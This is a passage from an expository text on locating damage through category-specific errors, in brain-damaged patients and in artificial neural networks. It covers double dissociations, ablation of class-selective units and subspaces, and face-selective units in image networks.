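Related simulations suggest that asking both what a pictured object is and which broad category it belongs to may locate damage better than asking only one of these questions. Davey, Frank and colleagues, in *A Neural Network Model of Visual Object Recognition Impairments after Brain Damage*, used the same sort of images and compared two designs of the semantic part of the network. In one design, early damage caused more errors in identifying particular animals and instruments than particular clothes or pieces of furniture. After late damage, knowledge of the broad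 category was consistently worst for furniture, because items such as lamps and wardrobes look so different that the network relied on its late connections to group them.

With that design, an investigator could ask "what kind of thing is it?" and "which one is it?", compare the answers across categories, and perhaps distinguish early damage from late damage. But the other design, which spread the late processing over several passes through the semantic layers, had less widespread category deficits and a different pattern of errors after late damage. Davey and colleagues concluded that the kind of errors depended on the variant. The two questions are therefore useful only if the investigator already knows how the network divides up its processing.

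### When the errors occur

A purely forward cascade has trouble explaining why healthy people name manmade objects faster than natural ones when the drawings are complete, but name natural objects faster when the drawings are broken into fragments. Christian Gerlach and colleagues proposed that the greater similarity in shape among natural objects has opposite effects on two processes. It makes *matching* harder because more stored shapes compete. But it makes *grouping* the fragments into a shape easier, because the candidates that become active early have much in common and feedback from them can help fit the fragments together.

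*Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* (Panis, Torfs and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to GA, a former professional musician. Herpes simplex encephalitis in 1990 had damaged both his temporal lobes, and the damage extended into the frontal lobes. He had great difficulty naming animals, fruit and vegetables, some difficulty with most manmade objects, and none with body parts. His basic perception seemed sound. Panis and colleagues reasoned that if he had lost stored shapes, he should lack the guidance that gives healthy people their early advantage with natural objects.

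They showed GA and seven healthy people the outlines of 51 manmade and 49 natural objects. Each outline first appeared as scattered fragments making up 10% of its contour. If the person couldn't name the object, the fragments grew to 12%, then 16%, 21% and so on, up to the whole outline on the tenth presentation. Everyone saw each object twice, once with fragments centred on the sharply curved parts of the contour and once with straighter fragments.

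The healthy people eventually named 99% of the objects and GA named 57%. An average of the time taken would leave out the 43% of trials in which GA never succeeded, and would make him look faster than he was. Panis and colleagues instead estimated the *hazard*, which is the probability of naming an object at presentation *t* given that the person hasn't named it before:

*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*)

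If someone names 60 of 100 objects at the first presentation and 10 of the remaining 40 at the second, the hazard is 0.6 and then 0.25. For simple, asymmetrical outlines with curved fragments, their fitted model gives these hazards:

| Presentation | Healthy, natural | Healthy, manmade | GA, natural | GA, manmade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10% of contour) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 3 (16%) | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
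| 5 (27%) | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

In early presentations, healthy people did better with natural objects for all types of outline except simple, symmetrical ones, whose overall shape reveals little about the object. With complex outlines, they later did better with manmade objects, as expected once the fragments are easy to join and only matching remains. GA did better with manmade objects from about the third presentation onwards, and his hazard for natural objects never rose above 0.15.

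Panis and colleagues concluded that GA's problem lies in the exchange between two levels of visual processing, one that groups parts and one that holds descriptions of whole shapes. Healthy people's final accuracy was 99%, so comparing final scores would have run into the ceiling problem that Laws described. Examining timing avoided this because the early presentations were hard enough to reveal a category difference in healthy people.

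The evidence for that site is weaker. At the first presentation of the outlines in the table, GA's category difference did not differ significantly from the healthy group's, and he named so few objects of either kind that a small advantage would be hard to detect. The contrast between him and the others appears from the third presentation onwards. GA's knowledge of meaning is also impaired, and Panis and colleagues don't rule out that this contributes. If meaning also helps to guide grouping, damage to that knowledge could remove the early advantage too. They argued that the other accounts of category effects have difficulty explaining an advantage that reverses over time, but neither they nor the proponents of those accounts had a working model that predicted how the hazards should change after damage at each site.

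Feedback also makes it harder to locate a fault by measuring between the stages. In the forward cascade above, a slow name level did not affect the form or meaning levels. With feedback, damage to a later level can lower activation at earlier ones, so a weak signal at the form level no longer proves that the fault is at that level or an earlier one.

### A category deficit that follows visual features

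The patient MS had encephalitis in 1970 that destroyed most of the underside of his temporal lobes. He has *agnosia*, an inability to recognise objects by sight, and for decades researchers have treated him as a clear case of damaged knowledge about living things. In *Visual features drive the category-specific impairments on categorization tasks*, Seijdel, Scholte and de Haan (2021) gave him two sorting tasks, each with two response buttons. He sorted 160 outdoor scenes into natural and manmade, and 80 pictures of dogs, cats, butterflies, flies, cars, buses, cabinets and chairs into animate and inanimate.

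MS was significantly better with manmade objects than with natural ones, as expected from his history, but significantly better with natural scenes than with manmade ones. If he had trouble with anything natural, he should have done worse with natural scenes too. His errors on natural objects were mostly on insects, which also doesn't fit a loss of the whole category. Seijdel and colleagues concluded that visual features, such as spiky shapes or straight lines, explained his errors better than category did.

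They looked for the same pattern in ResNet-10, an image-recognition network made of four blocks of layers. Shortcuts carry information past each block, so the network still produces an output when one is missing. The intact network got more than 95% right in every condition. Without its last block, it did worse on manmade scenes and natural objects, the same two conditions in which MS was weak. The network stores nothing about animals beyond a link between pictures and labels, so removing the block can't have erased knowledge of what animals are like.

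This supports a visual explanation, but it doesn't show that the last block corresponds to the site of MS's damage. ResNet-6, a shallower network with no lesion, had slight weaknesses in the same two conditions, which suggests that those pictures were harder. The damaged ResNet-10 also did slightly better on natural scenes than the intact one. In a task with two answers, a network that starts to answer "natural" more often will do better on natural scenes and worse on manmade ones, even if it hasn't become worse at telling them apart. Some of the category effect may therefore come from a shift towards answering "natural".

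Damage to any of the first three blocks produced an extreme version of this. The network put nearly every picture in one category, but the category varied between copies trained from different random starting settings. With the same block missing, one copy could fail on nearly all the animals and another on the vehicles and furniture, so someone who examined only the first copy might wrongly suspect that the block dealt with animals.

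The button presses don't show that MS's knowledge of living things is intact either. He has also had trouble listing living things from memory for more than 40 years, and that task involves no picture he could misperceive. Visual features may explain his errors in sorting pictures, and a separate problem may explain his trouble with lists.

### Evidence for a definite stage

Patients who all have trouble with living things can have faults at different stages. Humphreys and Riddoch, in *A case series analysis of "category-specific" deficits of living things*, needed further tests to separate seven such patients, whose difficulties had seemed the same. Some seemed unable to get from a picture to what they knew, some had lost the knowledge itself, and some had trouble mainly in retrieving names. Patients who had lost knowledge did poorly on questions about both the appearance and the use of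 living things, while those who had trouble getting to their knowledge did worse on questions about appearance.

*Highly selective category-specific deficits of visual processing* (2015) makes a more definite claim, since its full title places the deficits "at a stage of access to the semantic representation". It is a three-page report on agnosia in *Psychogeriatrics*, a journal of old-age psychiatry, though one library catalogue lists it under artificial intelligence. In a fault of access, the patient still recognises the shape and still has the knowledge, but can no longer get from the shape to the knowledge. Selective errors in recognising pictures aren't enough to establish this. The patient must also do well on demanding tests of shape and show normal knowledge of the same objects when asked about them in words.

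In a cascade, even those results can mislead. Suppose a patient's form stage reaches only 0.7 of its normal activation, but matching two photographs of an object requires only 0.6. The patient passes the matching test, so the form stage looks intact. The patient also answers spoken questions normally, because they bypass that stage. A tester would conclude that the route from form to meaning is broken, when the weakness is in the form stage.

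Tests of meaning can be too easy as well. *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* describes AA, a woman with optic aphasia, in which people have trouble naming things they see although they seem to know what the things are. She sorted 32 pictures into animals, vegetables and tools without a mistake, which the paper treats as evidence that she could reach their meanings. Her score shows that a good deal of information got through. But in Davey and colleagues' networks, knowledge of the broad category survived better than finer knowledge wherever the damage was, so someone with a partial fault in form or meaning might also sort the pictures perfectly.

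A highly selective deficit may also be a poor guide to how the stages usually fail. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* (Rice, Kerry and colleagues, 2021) describes 64 patients with damage to the underside of the temporal and occipital lobes. The researchers warn that studying rare, selective cases misses patients with milder or more general problems, as well as abilities that tend to decline together. *Visual Agnosia and Posterior Cerebral Artery Infarcts* describes another group, in which 20 stroke patients had at least one abnormal score. Six of them had a deficit for a single category on a single type of test, but only one met strict statistical criteria for a selective deficit, and his was for houses.

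The 2015 report is therefore weak evidence for a general stage of access that can fail for one category alone. A fault limited to one category is unusual, but where we locate it depends on how sensitive the tests of form and meaning are.

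## Double dissociations in networks without separate modules

Neuropsychologists have long used double dissociations to show that task difficulty alone doesn't explain a patient's errors. Many have also drawn the much stronger conclusion that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955. Some patients with damage to the temporal lobes have trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch. To show that this part of the brain serves sight in particular, Teuber wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had the reverse problem. His aim was to locate each ability in the brain. Later neuropsychologists dropped the requirement for different lesion sites and used double dissociations to argue for separate *modules*, components of the mind that can break down while the others keep working.

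The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), describes an early success of this approach. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient H.M. couldn't commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in order. K.F., who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, so K.F.'s long-term memory should have failed too. The two cases together supported a theory in which information reaches long-term memory by a separate route.

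### Two tasks that share one resource

Tim Shallice, who wrote the 1984 study of J.B.R. with Warrington, used the term *resource artefact* for a gap in performance between two tasks that arises only because one demands more of the same system. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones.

Two patients with opposite gaps can be a resource artefact as well. Suppose that a single component carries out both tasks. As damage to it grows, performance on task 1 holds up at first and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily:

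| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A (30% damage) | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B (70% damage) | 10% | 30% |

Patient A can do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B better on task 2 than on task 1, even if B only has more of the same damage. In that case, A does better than B on both tasks. Shallice therefore compared the patients with each other, requiring A to do better than B on task 1 and B to do better than A on task 2. A single component can't produce this *crossover* if more damage never improves performance, because the patient with less damage will do at least as well on both tasks.

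A crossover doesn't require a separate component for each task. Davies describes a system with two components that both tasks use, where task 1 needs more of the first and task 2 needs more of the second. Partial damage to the first component then mainly affects task 1, and partial damage to the second mainly affects task 2. He also repeats Shallice's example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see where the other can't, but it makes little sense to call the two patches of visual cortex separate modules.

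### Concrete and abstract words

The reading network in Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993) produced a double dissociation in much the way Davies describes. People with deep dyslexia sometimes misread a word as another with a related meaning, such as "forest" as "tree", and they usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. The patient P.W. read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, whereas C.A.V. read 36% and 55%. Their scores cross over, so a single shared resource can't explain them.

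The network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. A layer of ten hidden units linked letters to meaning, and another linked meaning to sounds. The network also had ten *clean-up units* for meaning and ten for sounds. Plaut and Shallice trained it on 40 words and gave the abstract words fewer features of meaning than the concrete ones.

The network computed a word's meaning through two pathways. The direct pathway ran from the letters through the hidden units and gave a rough version of the meaning. The clean-up pathway ran from the meaning units to their clean-up units and back, and gradually moved the rough version towards the exact meaning.

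Davies reports that removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to their clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones.

The difference comes from the number of features. A concrete word has many features that tend to occur together, so training makes the clean-up pathway good at restoring its meaning from a poor first version. This protects concrete words when the direct pathway is damaged. Abstract words get less help from clean-up and depend more on an accurate first version, so damage to the clean-up pathway affects them less.

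Every connection takes part in reading both concrete and abstract words, so neither pathway is a module for either kind. This is the theme of Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). John Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), accepts the result but thinks the remaining disagreement is about what to call a module. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defines a module as innate, hard-wired and closed off from other information, while the psychologist Max Coltheart requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that avoiding the word would cause less confusion.

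The errors can still help locate the damage. An investigator who sees mainly abstract words fail might reasonably suspect the direct pathway, but would be wrong to infer a store of abstract words. The evidence is only probabilistic, because random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. It also depends on concrete words having richer meanings, an assumption that Plaut and Shallice took from earlier theories and built into the network.

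### Small networks and larger ones

Plaut and Shallice's network had two pathways to damage, but Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for double dissociations in networks with only one route from input to output. A typical network had 8 input units, 16 hidden units and 8 output units. It learned to copy a string of eight 0s and 1s, but had to flip the last three digits if the first four were all 0s or all 1s. This gave 224 regular patterns and 32 exceptions, and each exception appeared twice as often as each regular pattern during training.

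They then damaged the network in different ways. The strongest dissociations they found were:

| Damage | Errors on regular patterns | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights scaled by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Noise added to weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One input connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
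| Another input connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

A network with a single route showed a clear crossover. Removing one connection caused errors on half the exceptions and on only one regular pattern, while removing another caused errors on 93 regular patterns and no exceptions.

But the network was so small that a few units and connections strongly influenced its answers, even though it had twice as many hidden units as it needed. Bullinaria and Chater concluded that these parts had no identifiable function of their own, so the double dissociation did not reveal one. The position of the errors could also mislead, because after some lesions the network got an exception wrong in digits that it only had to copy.

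Dissociations even appeared in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In 10,000 comparisons between regular patterns and exceptions, about 100 should have been significant at the 1% level by chance, but 806 were. This is presumably because similar patterns tend to fail together, whereas the test treats every error as independent. A different task, based on whether a count is odd or even, produced far fewer dissociations than chance would predict.

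In 1993 Bullinaria and Chater could only argue about what would happen in larger networks, but they published simulations two years later. Bullinaria reports that the double dissociations disappeared once the networks had enough hidden units, leaving only a single dissociation in which regular items survived damage better than exceptions. It made little difference whether the damage removed random hidden units, removed random connections, scaled down all the weights or added noise to them.

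This pattern follows from how such networks learn. When a network learns to read aloud, practice on "dint" also improves its reading of "tint", while practice on "pint" makes its reading of "tint" slightly worse. Regular items reinforce one another in this way, so by the end of training their outputs are further from becoming wrong than those of exceptions. If damage consists of many small losses, exceptions therefore fail first.

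The argument fails if removing a single hidden unit can have a large effect. Suppose the total input to an output unit is 5. Removing a hidden unit that contributes 0.1 changes little. But if one hidden unit contributes 12 and the others together contribute −7, removing that unit changes the total to −7 and reverses the answer. Bullinaria compared networks with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and different numbers of hidden units. Contributions larger than the total were common with 30 hidden units and rare with 100. He suggests that avoiding such effects may require tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

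Bullinaria later produced a crossover in a larger network. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 exceptions, and presented the exceptions about 30 times as often to compensate for their irregularity. After a few removals the network failed mostly on regular items, and after many it failed mostly on exceptions. The rates also differed depending on whether he removed hidden units or connections, so at certain levels of damage the two lesions produced a double dissociation. This requires a delicate balance between frequency and regularity, but real languages may come close to it, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

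Random damage may also fail to produce a double dissociation in a network that does have separate modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagined a network that does arithmetic, with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. If damage removes 20 of the 400 units at random, it will spare all the division units only about three times in a thousand. A brain injury may be more selective because neurons with the same function often lie close together, so random lesions in artificial networks are a poor guide to how often local injuries produce dissociations in patients.

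### Double dissociation as evidence

These simulations show that a double dissociation doesn't logically guarantee separate modules. Davies replies that neuropsychologists never needed a guarantee, because no science deduces its theories from its data, and he sees no good reason to think neuropsychologists believed they had a special rule for doing so. They infer modules because modules seem to explain patients' impairments better than the alternatives do. On this view, artificial networks are useful because they supply alternatives that researchers had not considered.

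This account of the history is a little generous. Teuber himself wrote that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation, and Bullinaria and Chater cite a 1976 paper according to which double dissociations should yield at least a list of the mind's subsystems. But the two sides largely agree about what the evidence can support. Bullinaria and Chater concluded that a double dissociation has no special status among the data a theory must explain. Chater later wrote that researchers must judge each case on its merits, in light of other evidence.

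Double dissociations may arise by chance rather than from separate modules. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), built a network with one route and one mechanism, and argued that its apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If damage at the same site has variable effects, a few cases will be extreme in each direction. Researchers who report only the most striking patients will then find double dissociations whether or not there are modules, so they need to know how many patients with less selective problems they left out.

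Even so, a double dissociation can count heavily against some theories. The patient K.T. could read regular words and made-up words perfectly, but only 47% of irregular words. W.B. could read 90% of real words and not even the simplest made-up ones. At least two theories of reading can account for both patients:

- In the *dual-route model*, one route looks up whole words and the other converts letters into sounds by rule. K.T. has damage to the first route and W.B. to the second.
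- In the *triangle model*, one route goes directly from spelling to sound and the other goes through meaning. The direct route can learn irregular words as well, but it may never master all of them if it can rely on help from meaning. Damage to the route through meaning then exposes its weakness, as in K.T. Damage to the direct route, or to the representation of sounds, explains W.B.

Damage to networks with only one route reproduces K.T.'s trouble with irregular words, but according to Bullinaria it can't reproduce W.B.'s trouble with made-up ones. The double dissociation is therefore evidence against a single route, but it doesn't settle which two-route model is right. It also doesn't show that each kind of word has its own route, since the triangle model's direct route reads both irregular and made-up words.

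### Modules that don't line up with units

All these experiments damaged particular units or connections, or changed weights throughout the network. Similarly, researchers usually ablate selective units in image networks and attention heads in language models. Such lesions may miss a function that is spread across many units that also serve other functions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, therefore looked for modules in combinations of units.

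In a network with two units, task A might depend on the sum of their activations and task B on the difference. If the activations are 3 and 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Setting either unit to zero changes both values, so it disrupts both tasks. Changing the activations to 1 and −1 makes the sum 0 but leaves the difference at 2. This removes the information for task A alone, even though neither unit is used only for one task. The sum and the difference each correspond to a *subspace*, a set of one or more directions in the space of possible activations.

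Saha and colleagues applied this to recurrent networks, whose activations at each moment feed into the next. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 tasks. The main comparison was between pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger, two tasks that have no computation in common. The procedure had four steps:

1. They recorded the network's activations, *h*, during both tasks.
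2. They trained a matrix *Q* that turned *h* into 256 new coordinates, *z* = *Qh*. One block of coordinates had to contain enough information for task A and another enough for task B. A third block held whatever was left.
3. They ran the network on new trials. At every moment they computed *z*, set the block for task A to zero, converted the result back into activations with the inverse of *Q*, and let the network continue.
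4. They measured accuracy on both tasks, and then repeated the third step with the block for task B.

They summarised the results with a *double dissociation index*:

DDI = max(min(*s*₁, *s*₂) − max(*c*₁, *c*₂), 0)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation targeted, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the drops on the other task. Suppose that ablating the first block lowers accuracy by 60 points on task A and 10 on task B, while ablating the second lowers it by 70 points on task B and 5 on task A. The index is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. If the second ablation had instead lowered accuracy by 40 points on both tasks, the index would be 0, even though the first ablation was selective. A score of zero therefore rules out a clean double dissociation but not a single dissociation.

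The results depended on how the units turned their input into output. *Softplus* units give only positive outputs, while *tanh* units give outputs between −1 and 1. The scores were:

| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation of the activations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

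In the softplus network, 74% of units were strongly selective for one of the two tasks, and ablating selective units worked well. Only 30% of units in the tanh network were this selective, and ablating them damaged performance on the other task too much. But Saha and colleagues did produce a double dissociation in the tanh network by ablating subspaces instead of units.

However, they had searched for that separation. During training, they kept the version of *Q* that gave the most selective drops in accuracy, and 0.47 is the highest score from any setting of the linear method they tried. The ranking of units involved no such search. A method that also used training but could only assign whole units to blocks is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.08.

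Saha and colleagues checked whether a flexible enough search would find a double dissociation anywhere. For pairs of tasks that shared much of their computation, even the best linear scores in the tanh network were 0.000 and 0.002. They also tested ten networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The trained transformations averaged 0.26, compared with 0.01 after training on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random transformations that distorted the activations just as much. So the search seems to find structure that is already in the network.

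The motion and colour networks also show that a probe can find information in a direction the network can do without. Simple regression found one direction in the activations that predicted the motion signal well (*R*² = 0.77) and another that did the same for colour, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The evidence from vision and language models is weaker, because Saha and colleagues did not test whether removing a subspace impaired the models' performance on a task. They trained transformations to separate the content of an image from its artistic style, and the meaning of a sentence from its grammar. They tested whether images or sentences that were close together in a subspace shared the property it was meant to capture. In the image model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share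 its style as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace. When the method could only assign whole units to the subspaces, this ratio was 1.1. A linear transformation can therefore separate the two kinds of information, but the model may not use them separately when it recognises an object.

Saha and colleagues define modularity by double dissociation, so their results can't show whether one implies the other. Two components that both tasks use to different degrees, as in Plaut and Shallice's network, could also give an index above zero. The subspaces are also of limited help in locating an unknown fault. An experimenter can remove a subspace on purpose, but a fault that disables some of a tanh network's units would probably disrupt several subspaces at once and cause errors on both tasks. A fault from poor training might follow a subspace more closely, since training adjusts many weights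 together, but the study did not examine such faults.

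## Class-selective and face-selective units in image networks

Saha and colleagues found modules in combinations of units, but most lesion experiments on image networks have targeted single units, or groups of units that respond to the same kind of picture. If a network fails on faces, the obvious place to look for the fault is in the units that respond most strongly to faces. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about how much such units contribute to a network's answers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured the damage.

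### A class-selectivity index

An image network sorts pictures into *classes*, such as "cat" or "truck", and a *selective unit* responds more strongly to one class than to others. Ari Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind measured this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* with an index adapted from research on single neurons:

selectivity = (*M* − *R*) / (*M* + *R*)

Here *M* is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and *R* is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. Their image networks were mostly *convolutional*, meaning they apply each small filter at every position in the picture. The researchers treated each filter as one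 unit and averaged its activation over all positions.

The index can miss units that respond to a whole group of classes. CIFAR-10, for example, has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that responded equally to all six animal classes and never to vehicles would separate the two groups perfectly, but its selectivity would be only 0.29 because the other five animal classes raise *R*. An engineer looking for the source of errors on animals could easily overlook it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and found similar results when they repeated their analyses with a measure that also detects information about several classes.

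### The dispute over single units

Morcos and colleagues studied a small network that read handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. If the networks relied mostly on selective units, removing those units should have hurt performance the most.

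Removing the more selective units did not generally do more harm to performance. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. The researchers concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

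However, they had measured harm across all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured it for each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet, an early and much-studied design, which they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. A unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels.

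The average hardly moves because there are so many classes. Bedrooms and youth hostels lost 38 points between them, which is about 0.1 points when averaged over 365 classes. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, one class could fall from 100% to zero and lower the average by only 0.1 points.

Gains on other classes can hide the damage further. If one class loses 20 points and 20 others gain one point each, the average stays the same. A class might gain because the missing unit had favoured a wrong answer for some of that class's pictures. Zhou and colleagues found small gains after ablations, though the classes that improved had no obvious connection to what the unit responded to. Because these gains were so small, the average in this network probably stayed stable more because of the number of classes than because of the gains.

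The bed unit was fairly typical. For more than half the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. No single ablation in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Removing a more selective unit lowered overall accuracy less, as in the earlier study, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more, so the two sets of results are compatible.

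The worst-hit of 365 classes will tend to show a large loss even if the damage has no pattern. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random directions in the network's activations, each a mixture of many units. The worst-hit class lost less than it did when they removed single units. Removing a unit therefore concentrates the damage in particular classes more than removing an arbitrary mixture does. The comparison did not test mixtures found through training, like those of Saha and colleagues.

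They also removed several units one after another, choosing each to lower accuracy on a particular class as much as possible. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the target class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. Recognising a class therefore depends on a fairly small group of units, usually more than one.

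### Why the preferred class may survive

An investigator might try to trace a failing class back to the unit that prefers it. Zhou and colleagues tested how well a unit's selectivity predicts which class will suffer most. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network, giving it each unit's selectivity for all the classes. On units from two other copies, it picked the worst-hit class 38% of the time, which is far better than chance for 365 classes but still wrong for most units. Two other measures of what a unit responds to did about equally well.

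One reason is that a strong response to a class doesn't mean that the network depends on that response. Here is an invented case, in which the network's answer is the class with the highest score:

| | Bedroom | Youth hostel |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the right answer over the next best | 15 | 4 |
| Part of that lead supplied by the bed unit | 10 | 6 |
| Lead after removing the unit | 5 | −2 |

The unit contributes more to recognising bedrooms than to recognising youth hostels, but removing it causes errors only on youth hostels. Other units also help to recognise bedrooms, perhaps by responding to lamps and curtains, and they keep the score for "bedroom" the highest. An investigator who saw errors on youth hostels and looked for the unit most selective for them could therefore pick an undamaged unit. The same problem of unequal margins makes it hard to compare animals with tools.

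### Networks trained to be less selective

Ablation can show that a trained network depends on a unit, but it can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. It may also miss an important function that several units share, because removing any one of them leaves the others in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed how selective the units became during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

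loss = classification loss − *α* × average selectivity

A negative *α* penalises selectivity and a positive *α* rewards it. Because the index is a smooth function of the activations, ordinary training methods can raise or lower it.

Lower selectivity raised test accuracy by more than two points in an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers could reduce average selectivity to two-fifths of its usual level without lowering accuracy, but reducing it to about a twentieth lowered accuracy by around two points. Rewarding selectivity, even slightly, made accuracy significantly worse.

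Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the selectivity had moved from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen there too. They concluded that selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for classifying images.

Losing a selective unit can still cause errors. A network can learn to do without a bed unit if training discourages one. But fault diagnosis deals with a network that is already trained, and if that network has learned to use a bed unit, it will misclassify youth hostels when the unit is gone.

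The experiment suggests that category-specific errors will be less useful in some networks than in others. If each unit contributes a little to many classes, a fault in one unit should reduce accuracy slightly on many classes rather than sharply on a few. Zhou and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a network with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. With dropout applied to the last convolutional layer, removing any one of that layer's units did much less harm to the worst-hit class.

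### Faces, bodies, scenes and written words

Human brains have regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. Damage or disruption to these regions can impair recognition of one category and spare others. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, asked whether similar groups of units arise in a network that isn't taught categories. They trained a version of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without the labels. The network learned to produce similar outputs for distorted copies of the same photograph and to keep the parts of its output from duplicating one another.

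They then located selective units in each layer in much the way that brain researchers locate selective regions:

1. They showed the network 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, along with 144 scrambled pictures.
2. For each unit, they compared the response to faces with the response to each of the other five kinds of picture in turn.
3. They counted a unit as a face unit only if it responded significantly more to faces in all five comparisons, after a correction for the large number of tests.
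4. They did the same for bodies, scenes and words, so that no unit could belong to two groups.

Unlike the earlier studies, they treated a filter's output at each position in the picture as a separate unit. In one of the later layers, 36% of units belonged to one of the four groups, compared with 15% in an untrained network, where the units' preferences didn't carry over to new pictures.

To measure recognition, Prince and colleagues trained a final layer to name the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. The undamaged network scored 61.5%. They then set all the face units in seven layers to zero at once and, without any retraining, measured the change in accuracy for each class. They repeated the test for the other three groups.

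ImageNet has no class for faces, so the researchers had to find out which classes each lesion affected. They used half of each class's test pictures to choose the ten worst-hit classes and the other half to measure the losses, so that chance losses would not exaggerate the damage. The ten classes chosen for the face lesion lost 53.2 points on average. The same ten gained 2.4 points when the lesion removed scene units instead. The other lesions showed similar contrasts.

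| Units removed | Some of the classes that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face | Dog breeds, seat belts, cradles |
| Body | Animals, clothing |
| Scene | Places, large objects |
| Word | Insects, padlocks, wallets, dust jackets |

Some of these results are easy to explain, since dogs have faces and photographs of seat belts and cradles often include people. The insects are more surprising. Prince and colleagues suggest that the units may respond to thin lines, which insects and letters both have, or that the result may reflect how little writing ImageNet contains. They also cite an earlier finding that a word-selective region of the human brain responds more to insects than to chairs or cars.

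An engineer who saw this network fail on insects would have little reason to suspect its word units. The name "word unit" comes from the pictures the researchers happened to use. If those pictures had included insects, the researchers might have called the same units insect units, or excluded them because they responded to both words and insects.

A group's activity predicted which classes would be harmed by its removal better than its name did. Before the lesions, Prince and colleagues measured how strongly each ImageNet class activated each group of units. Classes that activated a group more lost more accuracy when it was removed, with an average correlation of −0.57. An investigator tracing errors on insects could therefore start with the units that insects activate most, although this relationship accounts for only about a third of the variation in damage between classes.

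The researchers also removed random units, as many in each layer as there were selective units. The losses no longer varied meaningfully from class to class, and the correlation with activity fell almost to zero. The selective errors therefore depended on removing units with similar responses.

Face and scene lesions produce a double dissociation, but it doesn't separate two processing stages, because both groups of units span the same layers, from early to late. Prince and colleagues describe the groups as separable routes through the network that carry different kinds of content side by side. Errors on dogs and seat belts may show which route has failed, but not where along it.

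### Suppressing and driving face units

Units with similar responses are usually scattered through a layer of an artificial network, whereas neurons with similar responses often lie close together in the brain. In June 2026, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues described a network with a more brain-like arrangement, Topo-Omni, in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that processes images, sound and text, and gave each unit a position on a flat sheet. Further training rewarded nearby units for responding alike and kept the model's answers close to those of the original. Topo-Omni scored 43.8% on a test that combined pictures, sound and text, compared with 43.4% for the original.

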